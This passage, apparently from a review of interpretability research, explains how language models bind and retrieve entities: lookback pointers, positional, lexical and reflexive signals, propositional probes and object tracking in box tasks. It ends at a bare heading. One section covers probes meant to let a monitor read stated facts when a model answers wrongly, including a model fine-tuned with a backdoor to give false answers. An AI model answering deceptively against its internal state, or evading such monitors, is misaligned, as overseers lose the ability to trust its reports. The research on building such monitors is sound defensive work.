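Suppose the original story is the one above, but the question is about Carla and her cup, so the answer is "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and the question is the same. In one test, the researchers copied only the last token's vector from the second story into the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because it had already retrieved that word from the second story and the copied vector contained it. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer".

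"Beer" isn't the right answer in either story. The model's answer makes sense if the transplanted vector contained "first drink", which meant tea in the second story and beer in the original. A vector that already contained the word "tea" would have produced "tea", so this is good evidence that the model looks up the word in a separate, later step.

Another test changed the IDs at the drinks but kept the words. A second story had the same two sentences in reverse order, so "beer" belonged to the second character and "coffee" to the first. The researchers copied the vector at each drink in this story to the same drink in the original, which gave "beer" the IDs of the second character and the second object. When asked about Carla and her cup, the model then answered "beer" instead of "coffee". The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

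The most demanding experiment tested the claim that the model copies the source reference twice. The researchers swapped the IDs on the name and container tokens, so that Carla became the first character and her cup the first object. If both the address and the pointer come from these tokens, the swap should change both in the same way. "Coffee" would get the address "first character, first object", the question about Carla would produce the same pointer, and the answer would still be "coffee". The answer did mostly stay the same.

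They then repeated the exchange but held the drink tokens fixed, so that "beer" kept its old address, "first character, first object". The question about Carla now produced a pointer that matched "beer", and the model gave that answer. This worked in layers 20 to 34. The first result alone might only mean that the edit had no effect, but together the two results show that the pointer and the address both depend on the same source.

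In the 70B model, the researchers repeated the main tests on a small part of each vector instead of the whole and got similar results. In the two other models, they exchanged only whole vectors, to limit computation, and found the same pattern. Qwen also used both lookbacks in stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks.

The evidence from other texts is thinner because *BigToM*, an existing set of stories about beliefs, doesn't allow all of the same edits. In the tests that were possible, the 70B model used a pointer to the answer in layers 33 to 51, close to the range in the simpler stories. But the pointer lay along largely different directions of the residual stream. The model appears to use the same procedure in both sets of stories but encode the pointer differently.

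### When one character watches another

Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should know what is in her cup. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a visibility lookback. The model gives the sentence about watching its own ID. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another moves to the question as a pointer.

One test of the lookback account used pairs of stories in which Bob either could or could not see Carla. Copying the vectors of the visibility sentence from one story to the other changed the answer when done in layers 10 to 23. Copying the vectors of the question changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, copying either set alone did not work, but copying both together did. The lookback account predicts this because the address and the pointer are already in separate places in these layers, and they no longer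 match if only one of them changes.

The researchers are less certain what the visibility lookback retrieves. They suspect it is the ordering ID of the character being watched, but they couldn't establish this with only two characters. None of the three models could consistently answer visibility questions about three characters.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) builds on this work and reports that a belief the text states outright reaches the same place in the model without a lookback. The lookback account applies best to cases where the model has to infer a belief from what a character did or saw.

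### Three signals in longer lists

The stories about Bob and Carla contain so few items that "first" and "second" are enough to identify everything in them. In their talk *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger list the limits of this design: few models, one task, two groups of three items each, and a question that always concerns the last item in a group. Their own study, *Mixing Mechanisms*, uses lists of up to 20 groups, with questions about any member of a group.

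Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three signals that could guide the search. A positional signal represents the group's place in the list. A lexical signal represents the word in the question, so a question about Ann leads to whatever the text links with "Ann". A reflexive signal points directly to the answer's token.

The reflexive signal is useful when the answer comes before the word in the question. Suppose the text says that Tim loves tea and the question is "Who loves tea?" Attention only runs backwards, so the vectors at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, and the model can't use "tea" as an address to find "Tim". It can instead copy a reference to Tim forward to "tea" as it reads the text, which lets it point to the answer later without having to find it first. The reference is then copied to the "tea" in the question and on to the last token, and attention follows it back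 to "Tim".

Experiments that block attention between tokens support this explanation. When the researchers blocked attention in layers 8 to 12 from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token just after it, accuracy on questions of this type fell to 6%. For questions that can use the lexical signal, the word in the question already contains what the search needs, and accuracy was still 90% when that word could not attend to any earlier item in the list.

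In an ordinary text, all three signals lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers paired texts in which they lead to different ones:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second group | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third group | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth group | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
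| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the last token's vector from the second text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Ann is in the second group of the second text, so a positional signal should point to the second group of the original and produce "jam". A lexical signal for "Ann" should produce "ale", which Ann loves in the original. A reflexive signal should produce "pie". If the copied vector has no effect, the answer should still be "tea".

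In lists of 20 groups, the small model gemma-2-2b-it relied almost entirely on the positional signal for the first and last groups, but this signal accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the answers that none of the three signals predicted came from groups close to the right one, as if the model were using only an approximate position. The lexical signal was strongest when the answer was the last member of its group, and the reflexive signal when it was the first.

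In their talk, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that accuracy stays above 98% as the lists grow, while reliance on position falls, so the 20% figure doesn't mean that the model fails in the middle of a list. The intervention makes the three signals point to different answers, which doesn't happen in ordinary text. When the researchers made the positional signal match one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer those two signals pointed to.

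The same pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, and two of them did all ten, which included questions about musicians, laboratory experiments and variables in a computer program. Within the Qwen family, the positional signal was more effective in larger models. The number of groups mattered more than the length of the text, since padding short lists with filler sentences to the length of a list of 20 changed the results only slightly.

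Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups of a list weakened the lexical signal and almost eliminated the positional signal in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Is the reflexive signal really a pointer?

A simpler explanation for why the transplant produces "pie" is that the model might already have retrieved the word by that layer. The transplant would then carry over the answer itself rather than a pointer to it.

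To check this, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, a word that doesn't appear in the original. If the last token already held the answer, the model should say "cod" after the transplant. Instead, it fell back on the positional signal. The same transplant one layer later did produce "cod", so the model can give an answer that isn't in the text. At the earlier layer, the last token must have held a reference to "cod" that matched nothing in the original text.

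### A formula for combining the signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the model's answers with a simple formula. It gives the answer in group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also gives some support to neighbouring groups. Its width $\sigma$ changes with the place in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each support exactly one group. Converting the scores into probabilities predicts how likely the model is to choose each answer.

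They fitted the weights to gemma-2-2b-it's answers to questions about musicians. With lists of 20, there are 8,000 ways to choose the three groups, and they averaged over 150 transplants for each. They fitted the formula to 70% of these combinations and held back part of the rest for testing. They scored the formula by comparing its predicted probabilities with the model's own, and a score of 1 means the two are identical.

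| Version of the formula | Question about the first member | Middle member | Last member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
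| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The headline 95% agreement is the average of the top row. It measures how similar the probabilities are, not the share of answers the formula gets right. Using an exact position alone does slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely, because it assigns all the probability to a single group, which is often wrong.

Both the exact-position and blurred-position versions include the other two signals, so comparing them shows the effect of allowing the position to be imprecise, which raises the score from about 0.85 to 0.95. The full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on another task and in a Qwen model. It leaves out some details, for instance that the lexical signal becomes stronger when it points to a group near the one the positional signal points to. The weights also come from transplants in which the signals conflict,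 so the formula describes how the model resolves such conflicts better than how it processes ordinary texts.

### How far the word "pointer" fits

In a computer program, a pointer is a number that gives the location of a piece of data in memory. Following the pointer means reading what is stored at that location. The pointer contains none of the data, so following the same pointer can give different results if the memory contents differ.

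The lookback has this property, since "first drink" led to tea in one story and to beer in another. The binding lookback also returns a reference that the model then has to follow, much as one pointer in a program can lead to another. The reference to "cod" resembles what programmers call a dangling pointer, one whose target no longer exists. The steps Dai and colleagues used to move from one object to the next resemble crude pointer arithmetic.

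A computer can go directly to a memory address without examining anything else, because the address is the location. In a transformer, the address is instead part of what the token contains, so an attention head compares the pointer with the address in every earlier token. Computer scientists call memory that works this way content-addressable. If two tokens have similar addresses, a head can retrieve a mixture of both payloads, which never happens with ordinary pointers.

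The model's signal for position is also imprecise in a long list. Its signal for the tenth group partly supports the ninth and eleventh, whereas a program's pointer to item 10 refers only to that item. Retrieval by the lexical signal looks more like finding a word in an index than following a pointer.

A program follows one pointer to one place, but a model adds up several signals and picks the token with the most support. This makes retrieval less exact, but it tolerates errors better. A program with a slightly wrong pointer reads the wrong data, while a model with a blurred position signal can still find the right group if the lexical signal is clear. When the lexical or reflexive signal has no target in the text, the model can still guess from position.

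Still, the model uses both the blurred and the exact signals to search for information that stays at earlier tokens. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes binding as "retrieval-shaped" because the model rereads a fact from its source when a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a lasting slot.

A lookback only reads, whereas a program can also write through a pointer. The program follows the pointer to a location and replaces the data there, so every later use of the pointer returns the new data.

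## How can a bound fact be read out if no register holds it?

A model spreads the fact "Alice lives in France" across separate tokens for the name and the country, linked only by their matching binding IDs. To recover the fact, an outside observer has to find the tokens that stand for names and countries, then work out which country belongs to which name. An ordinary probe takes in one vector at a time, so it can find the names and countries but can't pair them.

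Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, automated the whole procedure. Their propositional probes turn a model's activations into statements such as LivesIn(Alice, France). They worked mainly with Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 further trained on instructions, and got mostly similar results with Llama 2's own chat model.

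### Probes for words and a score for pairs

Each text describes two people and gives each one a country, an occupation and a favourite food, six facts in total. The probes cover only 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods. Each of these four sets has its own probe, which identifies the member of the set, if any, that each token stands for. The probe has a direction for every word in its set, calculated from the average activation for that word. It picks the word whose direction best matches the token's activation at layer 20 of 40, or no word if every match falls below a threshold.

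A short look-up algorithm then pairs each country, occupation or food with a name. It computes the item's binding similarity with every name in the text and chooses the name with the highest score. The relation needs no probe, because a country in these texts is always the place where somebody lives. This shortcut would fail for a text that gives both a birthplace and a home. Dai and colleagues decoded relation numbers, with consistent results in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and these might help with such texts.

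### Finding the binding subspace

Two tokens can have similar activations for many reasons, so the score should use only the directions that carry binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt measured the difference between one ID and the next, but this didn't show how the ID at a name relates to the ID at its attribute. Feng and colleagues assumed that some matrix $H$ connects them, so that $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$ is large only when $k = k'$. They found $H$ by erasing the binding in a text and looking for changes that restored it.

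To erase the binding, they added half the difference between the two IDs to the first name and subtracted half from the second, which left both names with the same intermediate ID. They did the same to the countries. The model could then only guess who lived where. Next they pushed the names apart by a vector $x$ and the countries apart by a vector $y$:

$$Z_{E_0} + \tfrac12\Delta_E + x, \quad Z_{E_1} - \tfrac12\Delta_E - x, \quad Z_{A_0} + \tfrac12\Delta_A + y, \quad Z_{A_1} - \tfrac12\Delta_A - y$$

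Here $Z$ stands for the original activations at the two names and two countries. Let $F(x,y)$ be the average probability of the right country over questions about both people. With no push it is 0.5. Pushing only the names apart shouldn't help, since the countries would still look alike to the model, so what matters is the joint effect of $x$ and $y$. The mixed second derivative measures this effect:

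$$H \approx \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

A singular value decomposition, $H = USV^\top$, ranks the directions by how strongly they restore the binding. Feng and colleagues kept the top 50 of 5,120 as the binding subspace. The similarity of tokens $s$ and $t$ is the product of their layer-15 activations within that subspace, with more weight on the stronger directions:

$$d(s,t) = Z_s^\top\, U_{50}\, S_{50}^2\, U_{50}^\top\, Z_t$$

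To check that the model uses these directions, the researchers took texts about three people and exchanged only this part of the activations between two of the names. The model then swapped those two people's countries, whichever two the researchers chose, even though they had calculated $H$ using only texts about two people. Random subspaces of any size failed this test. A subspace trained directly on swaps between two people also failed, because it couldn't swap the second and third.

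The score is less reliable than the swaps. In a text about three people, it didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, and Feng and colleagues concede it may be too noisy for more than two people.

### How accurate are the decoded facts?

Feng and colleagues built the probes from simple template sentences, then tested them on stories GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kinds of facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. The table gives the share of texts with all six facts right and no extra ones, followed by the overlap, which is the number of facts in both the true and decoded lists divided by the number in at least one of them.

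| Text | Asking the model: all right (overlap) | Probes: all right (overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.97 (0.99) |
| Stories | 0.93 (0.98) | 0.55 (0.90) |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 (0.78) | 0.26 (0.78) |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.07 (0.49) | 0.98 (0.99) |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.04 (0.48) | 0.55 (0.90) |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.06 (0.51) | 0.24 (0.76) |
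| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.09 (0.68) |

One wrong pairing among six facts reduces the overlap to 5/7, or 0.71, so many texts could contain a mistake even with an overlap of 0.90. When a random subspace replaced the binding subspace, the overlap on template sentences was 0.33, the same as getting half the pairs right. Some of the Spanish errors come from the word probes, since the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of texts.

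Word order also affects the pairing. In texts like "Alice and Bob are friends. The latter lives in Italy, the former in Spain", the probes got both countries right 44% of the time. Independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time, and matching names to countries in order of mention would always fail. The subspace therefore seems to mix order of mention with the actual pairing. In most failures, the probes assigned both countries to one person, and accuracy rose to 76% when the algorithm could use each name only once. Extra words between a name and its country made no difference.

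### When the facts are right and the answer is wrong

Feng and colleagues built the probes for cases like those in the last four rows of the table, hoping that a monitor could recover what the text says even when the model's answers depart from it. The instruction "Always answer the opposite" made the model's answers much less accurate but barely affected the decoded facts. This is a mild test, though, because a model that gives wrong answers after such an instruction is arguably following it.

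Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model in the last row to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts, as an attacker planting a backdoor might. It no longer gave any right answers, but many of the decoded facts were still correct. Only 9% of the decoded lists were complete and correct, so a monitor of this kind could raise suspicion but couldn't replace the model's answers.

Feng and colleagues also tested gender bias, using texts that state the genders of, for example, a nurse and a CEO. The probe tests whether "CEO" is more similar to "male" or to "female" in the binding subspace. Both the model and the probe did worse when the text went against the stereotype, but the probe was significantly less biased. The researchers conclude that bias affects both the binding and the later step of answering. If so, decoded facts can contain some of the same errors that a monitor is supposed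 to catch.

### Two characters on one token

The propositional probes treat each token as carrying one name or one attribute. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether a token can carry information about two entities at once. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight fictional characters with four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave". They recorded the activations at the full stops in layer 45 of 64 and tried to decode the traits of all the characters introduced so far.

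A single classifier would miss a trait that the model represents in one way while describing a character and in another way afterwards. Their probe therefore combines several classifiers, called slots. For character $e$ and the activation $h_t$ at full stop $t$, it predicts

$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^\top h_t\Big)$$

where $W_k$ is the classifier for slot $k$ and the weights $\alpha$, also learned, determine which slots to use. Nobody told the probe what each slot should be for. One slot came to predict the trait of the character under description, and another the trait of the character just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call them the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

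Averaged over all characters and positions, the probe's accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with the four used in the main analysis, compared with about 7% for guessing among 15 traits. The probe was nearly perfect for the current character, strong for the previous one and much weaker for earlier ones, except the very first, which remained decodable throughout. Adding the second slot improved accuracy similarly in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B.

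The two main slots use largely separate directions. The correlation between their weights was only 0.11, so the model represents "this character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" quite differently. Separate probes for every position and character, without slots, showed the same overall pattern.

### Which questions use which slot?

To test whether the model uses this second copy, Bogdan and Lindsey used shorter lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny." In these lists, Alice's trait can be decoded from both her own sentence and Bob's. They changed the activations at one sentence or the other, running 200 trials for each kind of question.

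| Question | Effect of changing the current-entity slot | Effect of changing the prior-entity slot |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large | Clear |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | No clear effect | Clear, through the MLP layers |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Clear | Almost none |
| What is the tall character called? | Clear | None |

The prior-entity slot helps the model answer questions about how two neighbouring entities are related. For "Who came after Alice?", the model seems to search for a token marked "the previous character was Alice" and find Bob. To test opposite traits, the researchers added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" at the word "cool", and the model became more likely to report a conflict.

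But the model did not use the same slot when asked for a plain fact. If Alice was funny according to her own tokens, and Bob's tokens came from a text in which Alice was tall, the model was no more likely to say that the list contained a tall character. A probe could have decoded "tall" from Bob's tokens, but the model used Alice's. All of these interventions were on Qwen3-32B, so other models may use these slots differently.

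### Sentences that need two bindings on one word

Going back to the original tokens works as long as each fact has its own token. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote sentences that make this difficult, such as: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" has to stand for both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. The model then completes a statement such as "Bob is the one who prepares". They used 400 of these prompts and counted only answers that named one of the two objects.

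Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Larger open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, also made regular mistakes, as did some closed models such as GPT-4o. Two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded most consistently. A score of 75% wouldn't show that a model understands the sentences, since it could reach that score by storing one binding per object and guessing the other.

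Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Models also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets them store each fact at a different name. The shared word, rather than the number of facts, therefore probably causes the difficulty.

Nobody knows how these two models manage it, because Bogdan and Lindsey could observe only their answers. They might compress "Alice prepares" into a single vector, or keep two usable slots on "food". They might also avoid the problem by storing one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop. Models that reason in writing can also restate the sentence as separate facts first.

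### Is decodable information really going to waste?

In these experiments the model could read the fact from another copy. Other researchers have looked for cases where the model answers wrongly even though the right answer is decodable at the last token. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* as a gap between available and used information. The available information is the mutual information $I(V;H)$ between the right answer $V$ and the model's internal state $H$, and the used information is $I(V;Y)$, where $Y$ is the model's choice.

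Karim and colleagues use texts that assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and then ask for the first key's word. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, a probe on its final layer still found the right one 74% of the time. They compare this with 2% for guessing among about 50 candidate words. That baseline is too low, because only two of the candidates appear in the text, and a probe that only detected which words were present could be right half the time.

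Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, used the stricter baseline. Their texts pair eight entities with eight tasks, followed by random tokens and a question about one entity. On questions the models got wrong, a probe found the right task about 32% of the time, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. The probe therefore could not recover the right task for most errors.

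A probe can succeed by reading something that only correlates with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories but actually detects individual words. Ravulapalli and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the list fixed and changing only the entity in the question. The decoded task changed with the entity, so the probe was doing more than detecting words from the list.

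They also shifted the activations away from the model's wrong choice and towards the task that the probe had decoded, without using the right answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by an average of 17 percentage points, but by less than one point in the largest. Random shifts of the same size corrected far fewer errors. The decoded information can therefore influence the answer, but this doesn't explain why it didn't do so without the intervention.

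*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows with a small example why a successful probe can't establish that information is lost between the model's last internal state and the scores it gives to the possible answers. Suppose the right answer is A or B, equally often. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. It always chooses A, so it is wrong half the time, but the right answer can always be read from B's score.

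They then compared a decoder of the final state with a decoder of the scores on 193 questions that a fully trained Pythia-1.4B had got wrong, and detected no advantage for the final state. The test is too small to rule out a loss of information, but it suggests that "decodable and unused" should be taken to mean only that the model didn't turn the information into its top choice.

### Why a list of facts is not a running state

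With propositional probes, the observer's algorithm assembles the table of facts. It has access to every token in the text, and its output doesn't show that the model assembles a table too. The table would differ from a careful reader's if a text said that Alice lives in France and later that she has moved to Peru. Later text can't change the activations at "France", so the algorithm would still pair France with Alice and would list Peru as well. It has no rule for deciding which fact is current, and Feng and colleagues leave changes of state to future work.

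Bogdan and Lindsey's slots are a little closer to a running state, since one token holds information about more than one character. But a register would keep Alice's trait in a fixed place, whereas here it moves from the current-entity slot to the prior-entity slot when Bob appears, and usually becomes much harder to decode once Carol appears. On the box task, where the facts themselves change, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes recovered the opening contents with 54% to 87% accuracy, but the updated contents with at most 29%.

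## Does the model update its record as it reads?

Most of the evidence for binding IDs and lookbacks comes from texts in which nothing moves. When objects do move, a mark that pairs the peach with Box 1 can go out of date, so the model has to take later sentences into account. Tang and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B do this on the box task. Most of their detailed results come from CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model with extra training on program code.

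The researchers reworded the task so that every sentence names the object before the box, as in "The apple is in Box 0", which again rules out simple copying. In the main experiments, the model saw only the text and an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", without instructions or worked examples.

### Four hypotheses

Tang and colleagues compared two pairs of competing hypotheses, one pair about what happens from token to token in the text and the other about what happens from layer to layer at the last token.

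| | Step by step | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Along the text | H1: after each sentence, the model has an up-to-date record of every box | H2: the model gathers the facts about one box once the question names it |
| Through the layers at the last token | H3: the model applies the operations on that box one after another, in successive layers | H4: the model combines those operations in parallel |

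Even if H1 is false and the model keeps no running state, H3 is worth testing, because the model could still go through the events in order once it reaches the question. At "Box 1 contains the", it might compute what Box 1 held after the first relevant operation, then, a few layers later, what it held after the second. The layers would then act as a small automaton that tracks only that box.

### Probes for one box and for all seven

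To test H1, the researchers trained 100 global probes, one for each object in the task's vocabulary. Each probe predicts one of eight outcomes, the seven boxes or "not present". To test H2, they trained 100 local probes, which predict only whether an object is in the queried box. All the probes are linear and use the residual stream at the final "the", with a separate set for each layer. Most of the 100 objects don't appear in any given text, so a probe could score well by always predicting "not present". The figures below therefore count only objects that the text mentions.

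In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3 in every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes reached almost 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Probes that only had to detect whether the text had mentioned an object also did well. The last token therefore carries information about which objects the text has mentioned and which of them are in the queried box, but little about where the others are. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

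The global probes beat guessing, but this is weak evidence for a table. The vector at "the" contains the contents of the queried box, which a global probe can use to place at least those objects correctly.

A table could also be stored at some other token. Tang and colleagues tried the other words of the question and the full stop after the last operation, and "the" gave the best results. They also looked for partial records. The sentence "Put the watch into Box 1" might leave the full contents of Box 1 at the token "1", ready for a later question to collect. They trained probes on the last layer to read the contents of the relevant box from such tokens in CodeLlama-13B:

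| Token the probe reads | Accuracy | Share of the box's objects found | Share of "present" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The accuracy column is misleading because most mentioned objects are in some other box, so predicting "absent" is usually correct. The other two columns show that the contents of a box become readable only at the very end. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes on operation sentences found 51% of the objects, but only 15% of their "present" predictions were correct.

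This test has a gap, since the researchers probed the operation sentences only at the last layer. They chose that layer because the probes at "the" did best in the final layers. But at the final "the" the model is about to name an object, while at a box number in the middle of the text it is about to produce a full stop, so a record there could well be in an earlier layer. Another test partly fills the gap by training probes at the box numbers to predict everything that had happened so far to each mentioned pair of object and box. There were three possible answers, and the probes did little better than the one in three expected from guessing.

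### Do the layers replay the events?

To compare H3 with H4, Tang and colleagues trained more probes on the final "the" to read what the queried box had contained at earlier points in the story. If the layers replay the events, the oldest state should be easiest to read in the lowest layers and the newest in the highest. If the layers combine the operations in parallel, all the states should be readable in about the same layers, with lower accuracy for older ones. The probes should have some accuracy even for states the model never computes, because one operation leaves a box's contents largely unchanged.

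The results fitted H4. Accuracy for earlier states didn't peak in earlier layers, whether one operation or several had affected the box. The same was true in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers used only texts for which the model had answered correctly, so failed attempts alone don't explain why the peaks didn't follow the order of the states.

Small models trained on permutations do combine steps through their layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that the task explains the difference, because in the box texts every operation names the objects it affects. A model can go straight to "watch" and "peach" without working out what was in the box before.

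### Putting an object into a box

If the model gathers everything at the end, a newly added object should reach the answer by the same route as one from the opening description. Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads behind each kind of answer and found the four groups that Prakash and colleagues had described for static texts. The two kinds of answer shared many heads at the last token, but the heads that read the opening description were mostly different from those that read a "put" sentence.

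Different heads can still do the same job. The researchers replaced the group of heads that links an object to its box in one circuit with its counterpart from the other circuit. Of the four groups, this one was the most interchangeable, although the two versions had hardly any heads in common. In another experiment, they looked for the directions in the residual stream that carry an object's position to the last token. The directions found using described objects worked just as well for objects added by a "put" sentence, and vice versa.

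A "put" sentence thus adds another pair to the text, which the model marks and retrieves in much the same way as the original pairs, without revising any earlier record. After a single "put" sentence, CodeLlama-13B named a correct first object 91% of the time but gave a fully correct answer only 19% of the time. It usually listed either the objects from the description or those from the "put" sentence, and rarely both. The head-tracing experiments concern only the first object, so they explain how the model finds one item but not how it assembles a complete list.

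### Removing leaves a tag on the object

Removal is harder to explain as retrieval, because the right answer depends on leaving something out. Tang and colleagues first measured the model's score for an object as the next word, then measured it again after adding a sentence that removed the object.

The researchers expected the removed object's score to fall, but in CodeLlama-13B it rose. Adding a "remove" sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, perhaps because it made clear that the next word should be one of them. The removed object's score rose least, so it dropped behind the others in the ranking. It also dropped in the ranking, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a box that the question wasn't about. A reader who kept a table of each box's contents would treat that sentence as irrelevant to the question.

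The researchers then looked for a tag, a signal in the "remove" sentence that marks the object as gone. They trained 700 probes, one for each combination of seven boxes and 100 objects, to distinguish "never there", "there" and "removed". Within a "remove" sentence, the probes could detect the right status at both the object's name and the box number, mainly in the early layers. The signal at the box number was clearer at first but weakened steadily as the list of operations grew, while the signal at the object's name stayed about the same.

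Tang and colleagues suggest that this fading may explain why models track objects better when they reason in writing, since each written step keeps the relevant stretch of text short. This explanation fits additions better than removals, because removal depends on the tag that hardly fades, as the experiments described next show.

### Which tag does the model use?

A probe can read a signal that the model ignores, so the researchers erased each tag and observed the answers. Let $h$ be the activation at a token and let the rows of the matrix $W$ be the weight vectors of the probe for "never there", "there" and "removed". The null space of $W$ contains every vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, which the probe cannot tell apart. Projecting $h$ into it gives

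$$h' = h - W^{+}W h, \qquad W h' = 0$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. The edit deletes the part of the activation that the probe can read and keeps everything else. If the model uses the same directions to suppress an object, the object should reappear in the answer, and the rest of the answer should stay the same.

For each operation, the researchers applied this edit to 100 texts that the model had answered correctly. In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the tag at the object's name in the early layers brought the removed object back, but erasing it at the box number did not. Editing many layers at once, reversing the tag, and strengthening the opposite signal also failed at the box number.

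A correct method would need the tag at "Box 2" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", which the model doesn't use. By that point the model has read both the object and the box, so the tag can represent "the jar is gone from Box 2". The model instead uses the tag at "jar", before it has read which box the sentence concerns. That tag can represent little more than "the jar is gone", so the model suppresses the jar whichever box the question names.

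"Put" sentences gave a different result. Erasing the "there" signal at the box number made the model omit the new object and keep the old ones, so additions do depend on the box. Erasing it at the object's name worked less well. The model often dropped the old objects too, and in about 80% of the errors it named an object mentioned just before or after the intended one. This suggests the model was still following an order signal after losing the tag.

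When a sentence moves an object, the model combines the two procedures. It places a "removed" tag at the object's name and a "there" tag at the number of the new box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same division between the two tokens.

It remains unclear how the tag at "jar" lowers the jar's rank in the answer. Tang and colleagues tested whether the model passes on the position of the object to suppress, much as it does when retrieving an object. Transplanting the "remove" sentence from another text produced the expected change in only about 15% of cases, so the model probably doesn't rely mainly on position to suppress the object.

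### Three failures the tag predicts

The original box task can't expose this shortcut, because no object appears in two boxes at once. An object that leaves its box is then either gone altogether or somewhere that a later sentence names. Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of text in which suppressing an object everywhere gives a wrong answer, with 300 examples of each:

- The hat is in Box 3. A sentence removes the hat from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.
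- There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. A sentence removes the pill from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.
- A sentence removes the peach from Box 1. The next puts the peach in Box 0, and the question is about Box 0.

The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out and how often erasing the tag in the best single layer restored it in those cases.

| Test | CodeLlama-13B: left out | Llama-3.1-70B: left out | CodeLlama-13B: restored | Llama-3.1-70B: restored |
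|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an absent object | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Same object in two boxes | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Putting a removed object back | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The "absent object" test is open to dispute. The instruction to take the hat out of Box 0 is impossible to follow, and the scoring assumes that it changes nothing. A person might instead decide that the writer had confused the boxes and that the hat really was gone. The test with two pills is fairer because each sentence makes sense and the question has one right answer.

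CodeLlama-13B also leaves objects out of its answers for other reasons, so the failure rates alone would not prove that the tag is responsible. The last two columns strengthen the case, because erasing the tag in the first two tests restored the object in well over half of the failures. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, since they come from whichever layer worked best, but they still connect the mistakes to a specific signal inside the model.

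### Does the larger model follow the order of events?

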